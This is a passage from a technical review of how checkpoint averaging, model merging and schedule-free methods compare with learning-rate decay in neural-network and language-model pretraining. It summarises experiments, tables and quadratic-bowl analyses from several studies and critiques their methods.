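The algebra is exact, but it applies to updates computed at a high learning rate. A run that actually lowered the learning rate would reach different weights from the second step onwards, so its gradients would differ too.

To see how much this matters, suppose the weight in the one-weight bowl starts some distance from the minimum and trains for 1,000 steps without noise. One run keeps the learning rate at 0.1 and averages all its iterates. The other lowers the rate linearly from 0.1 to zero and keeps its last iterate. The table gives the share of the original distance that remains after each run.

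| Curvature | Constant rate with averaging | Linear decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | less than 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 9.9% | 0.7% |
| 0.01 | 63% | 61% |

At the lowest curvature, the gradient changes little over the 1,000 steps, so both runs make similar updates and end in similar places. At a curvature of 0.1, the constant-rate run gets close to the minimum well before the end, but its average still includes the early iterates.

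Averaging, however, reduces noise more than decay does. With a curvature of 1 and noise of variance 1, the average has a variance of about 0.001, while the decayed run ends with about 0.004 because it loses its ability to correct errors as its steps shrink. Averaging is therefore better than decay when noise is the main problem, but worse when the weights are still some distance from the minimum.

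Sandler and colleagues proved two limited versions of the equivalence between averaging and lowering the learning rate. If the gradient on any given batch stays nearly the same along the path, averaging and the matching learning-rate schedule lead to the same weights. If the iterates have already reached their stationary distribution, the two methods lead to the same spread around the minimum. For example, the mean of two widely separated iterates has half the variance of one iterate, and halving a small learning rate also halves the variance. They left the part of training between these two cases to future work.

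To test the equivalence on a real network, Sandler and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on ImageNet. At several points they branched off short runs with the matching learning-rate schedules and compared these with weight averages along the main run. For all three kinds of average, the validation accuracy and loss closely matched those of the branched runs. The results also held on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

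The averaged weights differed from those of the matching short run, although the two were much closer together than two independently trained networks would be. Over 1,000 steps, the length of the gradient on a fixed batch changed by less than 5%, but its direction turned by up to about 60 degrees. The assumption behind the first proof is therefore only roughly true, and the accuracies match even where the proof does not apply.

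### Merging checkpoints in place of a cooldown

Tian and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger network, Ling-mini, a language model with 16.3 billion weights that uses 1.4 billion of them for each token. Their method, Warmup-Stable-Merge, raises the learning rate to its peak, keeps it there, and averages saved checkpoints whenever someone needs a finished model.

The model had already trained on 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant rate. Tian and colleagues then switched to a smaller set of high-quality text and trained two branches on 400 billion more tokens. They lowered the learning rate in one branch, using the square-root shape. They kept it constant in the other, saved a checkpoint every 25 billion tokens and averaged the most recent ones. The table gives benchmark scores for the best checkpoint from each branch.

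| Benchmarks | Learning-rate decay | Merged checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 69.06 | 70.22 |
| Language | 67.78 | 68.67 |
| Mathematics | 57.49 | 58.81 |
| Code | 64.88 | 65.58 |
| Professional knowledge | 53.46 | 56.04 |
| Overall | 62.67 | 63.95 |

After both models received the same instruction fine-tuning, the merged model still led by about 1.2 points. This is the strongest evidence that averaging can replace decay, but the merged model was better only on benchmarks. Its language-modelling loss was slightly higher, at 0.697 against 0.675. The benchmark comparison also favours merging somewhat, because Tian and colleagues chose the best checkpoint by its benchmark score and could try averages of several lengths.

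The advantage was also smaller on ordinary training text. Tian and colleagues compared an average of four checkpoints with a learning-rate decay over 100 billion tokens at five points between 2 and 10 trillion tokens, and the scores were close each time. One possible reason for the larger gain on high-quality text is that a constant rate lets the model learn more from new material, while a decaying rate shrinks the updates just as that material arrives.

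How the average divided its shares among checkpoints mattered less than its length, except that an EMA did clearly worse. Equal shares scored 63.95 overall, shares that imitate the square-root decay scored 64.06, and an EMA scored 63.01. The 0.11-point difference between the first two is too small to show much. By the formulas of Wang and colleagues, giving the oldest checkpoint the largest share should increase both noise and lag.

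Tian and colleagues also varied the number of checkpoints they averaged within a fixed stretch of 80 billion tokens. The last checkpoint alone scored 60.33, while averaging two scored 62.77, four 63.36, eight 63.78 and sixteen 63.63. A handful of widely spaced checkpoints is therefore enough, which keeps storage manageable. Developers can also imitate many decay schedules with one set of checkpoints, whereas each real decay would require more training.

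Combining averaging with learning-rate decay brought no lasting gain. Averaging checkpoints saved during the decay did not improve on the decay alone. Starting the decay from a merged model gave an early advantage that disappeared by the end of the decay.

### A gap that averaging narrowed

Hägele and colleagues had earlier tested averaging on a language model with 210 million weights. They trained at a constant learning rate and averaged the weights over recent windows of steps. The best windows covered at most 2,500 steps, or 256 million tokens. Averaging cut the loss strongly throughout the run, but a cooldown over the last 20% of training cut it further. Ajroldi and colleagues also found on AlgoPerf that averaging had an effect similar to a shorter decay but could not fully replace decay.

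Hägele and colleagues trained models with 33 to 360 million weights on 10, 20 and 30 tokens per weight. Cooldowns matched separate cosine runs almost exactly, while weight averaging did slightly worse in every case.

Averaging is an imperfect substitute for lowering the learning rate, but it is still useful for predicting how loss depends on the amount of training. Researchers normally train each model from scratch several times, once for each training length, because a run with a cosine schedule gives a fair result only at its planned end. With averaging, they can train each model once and estimate the loss at every length, which halved the computation in these experiments.

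Hägele and colleagues measured the loss along the straight line between the checkpoints from before and after a cooldown. It fell smoothly all the way, so the cooldown had moved the network down within one connected low-loss region. An average of nearby checkpoints can reach the same region, though with some lag, which may be why averaging comes so close to matching a cooldown.

### Schedule-free training

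A more radical method changes where training computes its gradients. Defazio and colleagues introduced schedule-free learning in *The Road Less Scheduled* (2024). It keeps two sets of weights: $z$, which takes the gradient steps, and $x$, the running average that becomes the finished network. In the plain SGD version, each step first forms a point between them,

$$y_t = (1-\beta)\,z_t + \beta\,x_t,$$

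then computes the gradient at that point and applies it to $z$,

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta\,g_B(y_t),$$

and finally updates the average,

$$x_{t+1} = \frac{t\,x_t + z_{t+1}}{t+1}.$$

The method computes gradients at $z$ when $\beta = 0$, which makes it ordinary Polyak–Ruppert averaging, and at the average $x$ when $\beta = 1$. At a typical value of 0.9, $y$ lies nine-tenths of the way from $z$ to $x$, so the gradients come from points close to the network that training will return. This addresses the weakness of averaging after the fact, where the gradients come from the noisy high-rate iterates. The learning rate $\eta$ stays constant after any warmup.

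The choice of $\beta$ matters a great deal. Hägele and colleagues tried schedule-free training with AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, on their 210-million-weight model. AdamW has a second averaging coefficient, which tracks the size of the gradients. With the two coefficients at 0.9 and 0.95, the loss was clearly worse than with a cooldown and rose towards the end. With 0.95 and 0.99, the method did very well, but the cooldown still matched or beat it. Defazio and colleagues had noted that the best coefficients may depend on the length of the run, in which case choosing them requires some knowledge of that length.

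*ScheduleFree+* (2026) adapts the method to large language models and reports that its value depends on how long training lasts. With 20 to 100 tokens per weight, the final loss was no better than with a conventional schedule. With 1,000 tokens per weight, schedule-free training reached the same loss in 31% less time. Even in short runs, it lets developers stop training whenever they like.

### An average that lengthens with training

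Hägele and colleagues averaged over a window of fixed length. *Anytime Pretraining* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used a window that grew with the run and came much closer to replacing learning-rate decay. It measures training in multiples of the Chinchilla budget, which is about 20 tokens per weight, a rule of thumb for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of computation.

As a demanding baseline, they trained a 150-million-weight model with a separate cosine run for each of six lengths, from 1 to 32 times the Chinchilla budget, and tuned each run for its own length. They did the same for a 300-million-weight model, up to 16 times the budget. They then tested whether one run, trained without its length set in advance, could match all of these. A single long cosine run can't match the shorter ones, because its learning rate is still too high at the points where they end.

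They tried two schedules. One kept the learning rate constant after warmup. The other lowered it gradually according to the current step alone:

$$\eta_t = \eta\,\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{t+\alpha}}.$$

With $\alpha = 51{,}200$, the learning rate for the 150-million-weight model was still about a third of its peak when training ended after roughly 400,000 steps. Both schedules are horizon-free, meaning they don't require choosing the length of training in advance.

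In both cases they evaluated an EMA of the weights, updated as

$$\bar\theta_{t+1} = \tau_t\,\bar\theta_t + (1-\tau_t)\,\theta_t, \qquad \tau_t = 2^{-25/t}.$$

At step $t$, an old iterate's share of the average halves about every $t/25$ steps, or 4% of the training so far. For the smaller model, this half-life was about 500 steps at the Chinchilla budget and 16,000 steps at 32 times that budget. This growth fits the trade-off between noise and lag, which favours longer averages late in training.

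This moving average is almost the same as the one that Karras and colleagues used for image generation. Multiplying the factors $\tau_t$ together shows that this average weights each iterate by roughly the 16th power of its step number. The mean age of the averaged iterates is about 5.5% of the run, compared with 15% for the average that worked best for image generation.

Both horizon-free schedules stayed close to the separately tuned cosine runs throughout. Meterez and colleagues first chose the settings that did best over the whole run, which a developer could not do in advance. For a fairer test, they then picked the settings with the lowest loss at four times the Chinchilla budget and continued with those. Beyond that point, with a constant rate, the 150-million-weight model's loss was at most 0.0051 higher than that of the tuned cosine runs. With the gradual decline, it was at most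 0.0041 higher. The 300-million-weight model beat the cosine runs at every length from 4 to 16 times the budget.

These results differ from those of Hägele and colleagues, and the growing window is a likely reason. But the two studies also used different data, tuning and lengths of training, and Meterez and colleagues trained without weight decay. Neither study compared fixed and growing windows in the same setup, so how much the window contributed is uncertain.

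Another experiment by Meterez and colleagues supports the idea that learning-rate decay mainly removes noise. They raised the batch size from 256 to 4,096 sequences, which makes the gradients much less noisy. The constant rate with averaging then generally beat cosine at every length beyond the Chinchilla budget, and it also beat the gradually declining rate, because there was little noise to remove and lowering the rate only slowed training.

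### When is a constant rate enough?

Meterez and colleagues also proved a result for linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Their problem has infinitely many directions, with curvatures that fall off as one power law and contributions to the initial error that fall off as another.

If that initial error falls off no faster than the curvatures, much of what the model has to learn lies along shallow directions. Progress there is slow at any learning rate, so the rate should stay high. Earlier work showed that a constant rate with averaging matches the best that SGD can achieve in this case, up to constant factors, for any run length.

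If the initial error falls off faster, more of it lies along steep directions, which the model learns early. Noise then matters more, and a constant rate would have to be smaller in a longer run. Meterez and colleagues show that a rate proportional to $1/t^\gamma$ avoids this dependence. If the curvature of direction $k$ falls as $k^{-a}$ and its share of the initial error as $k^{-b}$, with $b$ between $a$ and $2a$, the best exponent is

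$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{a}{b}.$$

With averaging over a fixed fraction of the run, the error then shrinks at the best possible rate, up to constant and logarithmic factors. For $a = 1.5$ and $b = 2$, the learning rate should fall in inverse proportion to the fourth root of time, and the excess error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples.

The theorem shows that some learning-rate decay is still necessary with averaging, though averaging can remove the need to know when training will end. The theorem's exponents come from an idealised problem, and Meterez and colleagues did not estimate them for language models. They chose the square-root decline for their experiments because other work had found that the best learning rate shrinks roughly with the square root of the training length.

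*SwaFlow* applies the same growing average to a flow language model, which recovers all the tokens of a text from noisy versions of them instead of predicting one token after another, as most language models do. After training the 3-billion-weight model on 4 trillion tokens, its developers rebuilt an EMA from states saved every 20 billion tokens. The EMA's half-life was 1% of the training so far.

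Besides lowering the held-out loss, the EMA raised average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests from 41.8% to 43.4%, compared with 37.5% for guessing. Most of the gain came from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, on which accuracy rose from 34.4% to 42.6%. After instruction tuning, the EMA still led by 44.5% to 43.3%. These results show that averaging after training works on an unusual kind of model, but they provide little evidence about whether it can replace learning rate decay, because there was no decayed run for comparison.

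### Choosing the schedule and the average together

The experiments so far treat averaging and decay as rivals. Ousherovitch and Wang ask a different question in *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining*: if developers intend to release an average, should they still lower the learning rate as far? Their method returns a mixture of the final weights $\theta_T$ and the equal average $\bar\theta_T$ of the last few checkpoints,

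$$\hat\theta_T(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_T + \alpha\,\bar\theta_T.$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the final network, and $\alpha = 1$ gives LAWA. Values in between keep some of LAWA's noise reduction with less lag.

They tested it on a language model with 286 million weights, trained for 3,000 steps with a learning rate that ended at 5% of its peak. A full average of eight checkpoints from the last 224 steps was worse than the final weights by 0.0007 bits per byte of text. A mixture with $\alpha = 0.4$, which gives the final checkpoint 65% of the weight and each of the other seven 5%, was better than the final weights by 0.0008. Tian and colleagues did not try such partial averages, which may explain why they found no benefit from averaging within a decay.

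Ousherovitch and Wang then stopped the decay earlier, at 10% or 15% of the peak rate. The table shows how the loss changed compared with ending at 5%, averaged over five orderings of the training data. The partial average uses $\alpha = 0.55$.

| Final learning rate | Change for the final weights | Change for the partial average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of peak | +0.0009 | −0.0005 |
| 15% of peak | +0.0038 | −0.0008 |

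A higher final learning rate therefore makes the final weights worse and the averaged weights better, although the improvement at 10% is within the uncertainty. Anyone who tunes the schedule on the final weights before adding averaging will choose too low a final rate. The same pattern appeared, but about half as strongly, when AdamW replaced the model's main optimiser.

A two-checkpoint example links this finding to the algebra at the start of the section. Suppose the average contains only the checkpoints before and after one update $u$. Then

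$$\hat\theta = \theta_0 + \left(1-\frac{\alpha}{2}\right)u,$$

so the mixture shrinks the update, and the best learning rate is larger by a factor of $1/(1-\alpha/2)$. With a full average, the best rate doubles. In this example, the larger step exactly cancels the shrinking, so averaging gains nothing over a well-chosen rate. Any real gain has to come from longer stretches of training, in which larger steps carry the network further before the average removes their noise.

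The gains are small. Partial averaging and the higher final rate together improved the 286-million-weight model by about 0.0016 bits per byte. On a larger model, the combination lowered the loss from 0.7202 to 0.7196, and it helped in all three repetitions. The result was less certain on a benchmark of how quickly training reaches the ability of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. The average score of three runs passed the threshold, but only one of the runs did.

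### Pulling the weights towards their average

Au and Block go a step further in *Training for the Model You Return* and let the average influence training itself. Their method, PACE, keeps an EMA $\bar\theta$ and pulls the current weights towards it at each step:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,g_B(\theta_k) + C\,(\bar\theta_k - \theta_k).$$

Here $C$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each weight, which sets how strongly that weight is pulled toward its average. At 0 the weight trains as usual, and at 1 it moves all the way to its average.

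The rule comes from a problem in control theory. Au and Block start with noisy training in a quadratic bowl and allow an extra push at every moment. They then look for the pushes that bring the final average closest to the minimum, with a penalty on the total size of the pushes. The exact solution requires the curvature and a running estimate of where the minimum is. For the practical version, they use the EMA as that estimate, replace plain SGD with AdamW and set the pull on weight $i$ to

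$$C_i = \min\left(\frac{\eta\,c}{(1+t)^{\kappa}\,(\sqrt{v_i}+\varepsilon)},\; 1\right).$$

Here $v_i$ is AdamW's running mean of the squared gradient, so the pull is stronger on weights with small gradients. The constant $c$ sets the pull's strength, $\kappa$ makes it fade over time, and $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero.

In the one-weight bowl, the pull reduces noise but slows progress. With a curvature of 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and an EMA that moves 1% of the way to the newest iterate at each step, a pull of 0.1 roughly halves the variance of the average but roughly doubles the time the average takes to approach the minimum. Au and Block prove that in any quadratic bowl some pull lowers the eventual error, and that in some bowls it does so by an arbitrarily large factor. Their proof concerns the error after unlimited training, so it doesn't account for the slower progress.

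For convex losses in general, the bound proved for PACE shrinks with the length of training as fast as the usual one for SGD, but it is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{2-b}/b$, where $b$ is the share of the newest iterate in the EMA. For $b = 0.001$, the factor is about 1,400. The case for PACE on real networks therefore depends on experiments.

Au and Block fine-tuned three language models with 1 to 2 billion weights on a set of conversations. On all three, PACE with a constant learning rate reached a lower validation loss than AdamW with its best decay schedule, with or without an EMA. They also trained a 124-million-weight GPT-2 from scratch on 2.5 billion tokens, roughly its Chinchilla budget, and PACE again did better than both alternatives. PACE performed about as well as schedule-free training. For one of the models, PACE took 10 hours and schedule-free training took 12, but PACE has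 to store one more copy of the weights.

Most of these comparisons rest on a single run per setting, though smaller checks with three runs gave the same ranking. PACE also has more settings to tune than an ordinary EMA, and nobody has reported results for pretraining at larger sizes. PACE with a constant learning rate beat AdamW with a decaying one, but Au and Block usually got their lowest losses by combining PACE's pull with a decaying learning rate.

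## How are checkpoints averaged in language-model training?

Developers of large language models describe a simpler kind of averaging than PACE or schedule-free training, which change how a network trains. The developers train as usual, save checkpoints and average some of them afterwards. They have to decide how many checkpoints to use, how far apart to take them and how much each should count.

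### High learning rates and wide spacing

In *Early Weight Averaging meets High Learning Rates for LLM Pre-training*, Sanyal, Neerkaje and colleagues (2023) used LAWA from early in pretraining. They trained three GPT-2-style models on 9 billion tokens of web text, with learning rates ten times the tuned values in an earlier recipe. The table shows validation losses after 70,000 steps.

| Weights | No averaging | EMA | SWA | LAWA |
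|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.963 | 2.949 | 2.952 | 2.917 |
| 355 million | 2.855 | 2.845 | 2.837 | 2.819 |
| 770 million | 2.977 | 2.968 | 2.961 | 2.908 |

LAWA did best at every model size, but the comparison favored it. Without averaging, the largest model ended with a higher loss than the smallest. This suggests poor tuning, so LAWA may have partly compensated for a learning rate that was too high. The EMA was also a weak baseline, because its decay of 0.9 per step averages over too few steps.

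Sanyal and colleagues also trained the smallest model at the tuned rate. Training at the higher rate progressed faster at first but ended with a worse loss, and averaging largely closed that gap. Averaging checkpoints that were further apart helped more, particularly in larger models. They attribute this to distant checkpoints making more varied predictions. The bowl model suggests a simpler explanation, that neighbouring checkpoints share most of their noise.

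They then averaged published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models, using the last five, spaced about 2 billion tokens apart. For the model with 6.9 billion weights, averaging lowered perplexity on WikiText from 14.25 to 13.55 about a third of the way through training, but only from 11.70 to 11.61 at the end.

### Ten checkpoints, billions of tokens apart

*Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested averaging on much larger models at ByteDance. The dense models, which use all their weights for every token, had 411 million to 70 billion weights. The mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, had up to 200 billion in total. All used a warmup-stable-decay schedule.

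Merging checkpoints helped considerably while the learning rate was constant. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, it raised the score of a 13-billion-weight model from 31.1 to 36.6, and that of a 100-billion-weight model from 54.3 to 61.6. Merging checkpoints from early in the learning-rate decay gave scores close to those at the end.

Li and colleagues tested whether merging could replace learning-rate decay by splitting the training of the 13-billion-weight model into two branches after 1.4 trillion tokens. Over the next 250 billion tokens, one branch kept its learning rate constant and the other lowered it. Merged checkpoints from the constant branch scored well above the decaying branch at first and about the same later. Merging can therefore be used to estimate how good a model would be after a decay without running one.

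The best spacing between checkpoints grew with the size of the model.

| Weights used per token | Total weights | Best spacing | Span of ten checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 7 billion | 4 billion tokens | 36 billion tokens |
| 1.3 billion | 13 billion | 8 billion tokens | 72 billion tokens |
| 10 billion | 100 billion | 80 billion tokens | 720 billion tokens |

Li and colleagues connect this to the larger batches that developers use for larger models. With larger batches, training on the same number of tokens takes fewer steps, so the best spacing grows less in steps than in tokens.

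Merging widely spaced checkpoints can give poor results early in training. After 204 billion tokens, merging ten checkpoints of the 13-billion-weight model at intervals of 16 billion tokens gave a worse model than no merging. The oldest of those checkpoints had seen only 60 billion tokens, so the average was far behind the newest checkpoint. At that stage, averaging weights that rose linearly towards the newest checkpoint worked best. Later the choice of averaging weights hardly mattered, and Li and colleagues settled on equal weights. By the end of training, merging 15 checkpoints scored nearly one point higher than merging three, but Li and colleagues used ten to limit the resources needed.

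They also tried merged models as starting points for further training. Losses were slightly lower at first, but the advantage faded and final performance was about the same. Gradients were steadier when fine-tuning started from a merged model.

Merging checkpoints may help with loss spikes, sudden jumps in the loss from which a run may not recover. Li and colleagues provoked a spike in a 3.3-billion-weight model by setting a very high learning rate. They then merged three checkpoints from before the spike and resumed training, and the new run passed the same point without a spike. However, they didn't compare this with restarting from a single earlier checkpoint, so it isn't clear that merging made the difference.

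### When does a merged model beat the latest checkpoint?

Li and colleagues explain merging with a quadratic approximation to the loss. Let $\delta_i$ be the displacement of checkpoint $i$ from the minimum and $H$ the Hessian there. The merged model has a lower loss than the average of its $k$ members' losses when

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ne i}\delta_i^\top H\,\delta_j < (k-1)\sum_i \delta_i^\top H\,\delta_i.$$

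They conclude that merging works when checkpoints have complementary errors, which make the terms on the left negative. But a bowl that curves upwards in every direction is convex, so the inequality holds for any set of checkpoints that aren't identical. The gain is

$$\frac1k\sum_i L(\theta_i) - L(\bar\theta) = \frac{1}{2k}\sum_i(\theta_i-\bar\theta)^\top H\,(\theta_i-\bar\theta),$$

which is small when the checkpoints are close together, as they are after a long decay.

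Developers want the averaged weights to have a lower loss than the latest checkpoint, which is harder than getting below the checkpoints' average loss. For example, in a bowl-shaped loss with one weight and a curvature of 1, a latest checkpoint at 1 has an excess loss of 0.5.

| Position of the earlier checkpoint | Mean excess loss of the two | Excess loss after merging |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
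| −3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Merging beats the checkpoints' average performance in every row, but it beats the latest checkpoint only in the last row. In the first row, the network is still approaching the minimum from one side, so averaging only pulls the weights back toward earlier positions, farther from it. Complementary errors matter for whether merging beats the latest checkpoint.

### What developers did for released models

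According to Li and colleagues, the technical reports for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 mention merging during pretraining but do not give the details. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a full recipe for a mixture-of-experts model with 688 billion weights. The developers lowered the learning rate in stages to a tenth of its peak and kept it there for the final stages of training. They then merged the last six checkpoints, which were 25 steps (about 1.6 billion tokens) apart, and gave more weight to the later ones. The merge included the router, the part of the network that chooses which experts process each token.

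The six checkpoints span about 8 billion tokens, or 0.1% of pretraining, and their spacing is a fiftieth of what Li and colleagues recommend for a 100-billion-weight model. The lower learning rate and the emphasis on recent checkpoints suggest a cautious merge with very little lag. SK Telecom reports that the merged model was better than any of the six, but gives no scores in its account of the merge.

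The recipe takes its name from Warmup-Stable-Merge, but it merges checkpoints after a decay rather than replacing the decay with merging. Its averaging weights, labelled "1−√", also seem to follow a different rule from the method of Tian and colleagues, which gives the oldest checkpoint the largest share when it imitates a square-root decay.

Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, trained a model on 20 trillion tokens at a learning rate of 0.001, lowered the rate to 0.00001 over 5 trillion more, and held it there for another 1.58 trillion. They then tried a final decay to zero but discarded the resulting checkpoints because benchmark scores did not clearly improve. Reducing noise further had little benefit by then, so averaging checkpoints at that point, with the rate at 1% of its peak, would probably have gained little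 too.

### Moving the average forwards

If an average lags behind training, moving it forwards might improve it. *Extra-Merge* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this without computing new gradients, for example on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights.

1. Every 500 steps, average the last eight checkpoints.
2. Take the four latest averages and find the direction in which they vary most.
3. Move the newest average forwards in that direction, in steps a tenth as long as the distance along it between the last two averages. Measure the validation loss after each step.
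4. Stop when the loss is higher than it was at the start, and keep the best point.

If the centre of the iterates drifts steadily, an equal average of eight checkpoints lags 3.5 checkpoint intervals behind it. The first 35 steps of the search would therefore only remove this lag, and any further steps would go past the current centre.

Zhou and colleagues chose this direction after measuring the loss along straight lines between successive checkpoints. The loss dipped in the middle between ordinary checkpoints, as it would if the weights were bouncing between the sides of a valley, but fell steadily from one average to the next. Five successive averages also lay almost on a straight line, with more than 94% of their variance in one direction.

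This straightness is weak evidence of drift, because averaging can also straighten a random walk. Zhou and colleagues argue that it would not, since it would shrink the cloud of points equally in all directions. But successive averages of eight checkpoints share seven of them, so their movements are strongly correlated. For a random walk in many dimensions with no drift, five successive averages would have about 96% of their variance in one direction, and sixteen would have about 84%. The measured value for sixteen was also above 80%. If the checkpoints fluctuated independently around a fixed point, the figure for five averages would be only about 65%. The straight path is therefore evidence against a fixed centre, but it is consistent with both steady drift and diffusion.

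The drop in loss when the average is extrapolated forwards is better evidence of drift. In GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 124 million to 2 billion parameters, ordinary averages lost their advantage over the latest weights as the learning rate fell, but extrapolated averages kept theirs. Extrapolation also helped when Zhou and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 with a different optimiser, Muon.

On Pythia-12B, the mean score on four benchmarks was 56.88 for the latest checkpoint, 57.07 for an equally weighted average of checkpoints and 57.47 after extrapolation. Zhou and colleagues chose how far to extrapolate using this same mean score, so extrapolation could not score below the equal average, and its benefit is probably overstated.

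### Matching a decay in a quadratic bowl

Averaging checkpoints from a constant-learning-rate run can imitate learning-rate decay, but the average reuses that run's updates, while a real decay would compute new ones from different weights. *QAM* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) chooses each checkpoint's share of the average to correct for this difference. The correction is exact when the loss is quadratic and the gradients have no noise.

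In a bowl with one weight and its minimum at zero, each step at the constant rate multiplies the weight by some number $t$. Checkpoint $i$ is therefore at $t^i$ times the starting position. If a decay would scale update $j$ by $W_j$, that step would multiply the weight by $1-W_j+W_jt$ instead. The end of the decayed run is the product of these factors, which expands into

$$\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}(1-W_j+W_jt) = q_0+q_1t+\dots+q_kt^k.$$

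Giving checkpoint $i$ the share $q_i$ reproduces the end of the decayed run, whatever the curvature.

Suppose the decay would scale two updates by two-thirds and one-third. Tian and colleagues' rule gives each of the three checkpoints a share of one-third, while QAM gives them shares of 2/9, 5/9 and 2/9. If a weight starts at 1 and each undecayed step halves it, the equal average is 0.583 and the QAM average is 0.556, which is exactly where the decayed run ends.

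To achieve this match, QAM reduces noise less than an equal average with the same mean age. If the checkpoints' noise is independent, QAM leaves 41% of the noise variance, while the equal average leaves 33%. For losses that are not quadratic, no rule can always recover the decayed run from checkpoints alone. Wang, Kong and colleagues prove this by constructing two losses that produce identical checkpoints at a constant learning rate but different results after the rate decays.

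They tested QAM on public checkpoints of SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, and OpenEuroLLM Prelude, with 9 billion. They compared it with the rule of Tian and colleagues, using the same checkpoints and target decay for both methods in each comparison. The results below count comparisons across six groups of abilities, three decay shapes and both models.

| Window | Training covered, SmolLM3 | Training covered, Prelude | Comparisons in which QAM scored higher |
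|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.40 trillion tokens | 0.36 trillion tokens | at most 15 of 36 |
| Intermediate | 0.90 trillion tokens | 0.76 trillion tokens | 28 of 36 |
| Long | 1.40 trillion tokens | 1.56 trillion tokens | 29 of 36 |

The largest differences were in mathematics, where QAM led by 33 to 36 points on Prelude's long window, partly because the competing merged model failed to generate proper answers. In a tougher comparison on GSM8K, the older rule used its best window and decay shape, but QAM with a linear decay still scored 1.6 to 2.1 points higher. For short windows, though, there is little reason to prefer QAM. None of these tests compared a QAM average with a model that had gone through the decay QAM imitates. The two models were also trained with Adam, for which the exact result does not hold.

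### Averaging across branches of training

Averaging checkpoints from one run, even over a long stretch, can't remove an error that they all share. *Trajectory Soup* (Huang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore averages checkpoints across several runs that branch off from one pretrained checkpoint. These are mid-training runs, a later stage in which developers train a model on data chosen to improve particular skills.

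The branches differ in settings such as data order, learning rate or optimiser. Huang, Tian and colleagues accept a branch only if its training loss stays within 1% of the standard run's. They average the checkpoints with the lowest validation losses within each branch, then average the results across branches. The shared starting point makes the branches more likely to stay in one basin. In their tests, points between two branch averages had lower validation loss than either average.

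In a quadratic bowl, the expected excess loss after averaging is

$$B + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{N K_{\text{eff}}} + \frac{V_{\text{between}}}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of branches and $K_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of independent checkpoints per branch. $V_{\text{within}}$ comes from fluctuations within a branch, $V_{\text{between}}$ from errors that persist throughout it, and $B$ from errors that averaging can't remove. If both variances are 1, averaging ten independent checkpoints from one branch leaves 1.1 in addition to $B$, while averaging five from each of two branches leaves 0.6. Slow movement along shallow directions is one likely source of persistent errors.

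The main experiment used a mixture-of-experts model with 7.9 billion weights. "Equal budget" means the branches together trained on as many tokens as the single run, and "larger budget" means every branch trained for the full length.

| Method | Mid-training score | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average within one run | 68.55 | 61.11 |
| Average of the branches' final checkpoints, equal budget | 68.43 | 61.05 |
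| Trajectory Soup, equal budget | 68.72 | 61.39 |
| Average of the branches' final checkpoints, larger budget | 68.67 | 61.23 |
| Trajectory Soup, larger budget | 68.96 | 61.52 |

With equal budgets, the gain over averaging checkpoints from one run was 0.17 points, or 0.28 after fine-tuning. These differences are small, especially since each mid-training score is the best of several configurations. Using five full-length branches instead of two raised the best score only from 68.79 to 69.08.

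More branches also provide more checkpoints to choose from, which could explain their advantage. To test this, Huang, Tian and colleagues merged either twelve checkpoints from one run or six from each of two, with the same number of candidates in both cases. Two branches did better throughout, but they also used twice as much training. The equal-budget results are therefore a fairer guide to whether branching is worthwhile. The larger-budget results matter when a single run has stopped improving, as happened in this study, where single-run scores levelled off and eventually fell with more training.

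### Steadier benchmark scores

Developers often choose a checkpoint by its benchmark scores, which can rise and fall even when the model is improving overall. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, tracked seven models with 150 million to 13 billion weights, trained on Japanese, English and code. The 13-billion-weight model's score on multiple-choice questions averaged 0.507 over the last fifth of its checkpoints, with a standard deviation of 0.029. The model kept switching between right and wrong answers to the same questions. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

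Nishida and colleagues compared averaging the weights of 2 to 20 recent checkpoints with taking a vote among their answers. Voting works only for tasks with a fixed set of options and requires running every checkpoint. Both methods made scores steadier, but weight averaging tended to raise the mean score more, particularly with many checkpoints.

The scores of averaged checkpoints are steadier partly because two successive averages of 20 checkpoints share 19 of them. Nishida and colleagues also argue that, to first order, the averaged network's score equals the mean score of its members. This explains why the scores fluctuate less but not why they are higher. The improvement must come from effects the approximation omits, such as the curvature that lets an average of weights score higher than its members.

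### Rounding the weights after training

Developers often reduce the memory a finished model needs by quantising it, which means rounding its weights to a small set of values. Each weight can take 16 possible values at 4 bits and four at 2 bits. If one model has a lower loss than another before quantisation, it can still have a higher loss afterwards.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) found in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* that learning-rate decay made models more sensitive to rounding, so they looked for an alternative. They trained a 160-million-weight model on 100 billion tokens at a constant learning rate and compared LAWA averages with several cooldowns. After rounding to 3 bits, the averaged models could match or beat the decayed ones.

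The best way to average checkpoints depends on how coarsely the averaged model is then quantised, or rounded. In their study separating lag from noise, Wang, Shen and colleagues tested language models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They saved ten checkpoints 500 steps apart near the end of training, averaged them in different ways and quantised the results. For the smallest model, favouring recent checkpoints worked better at 4 bits, but weighting all ten equally worked better at 2 bits.

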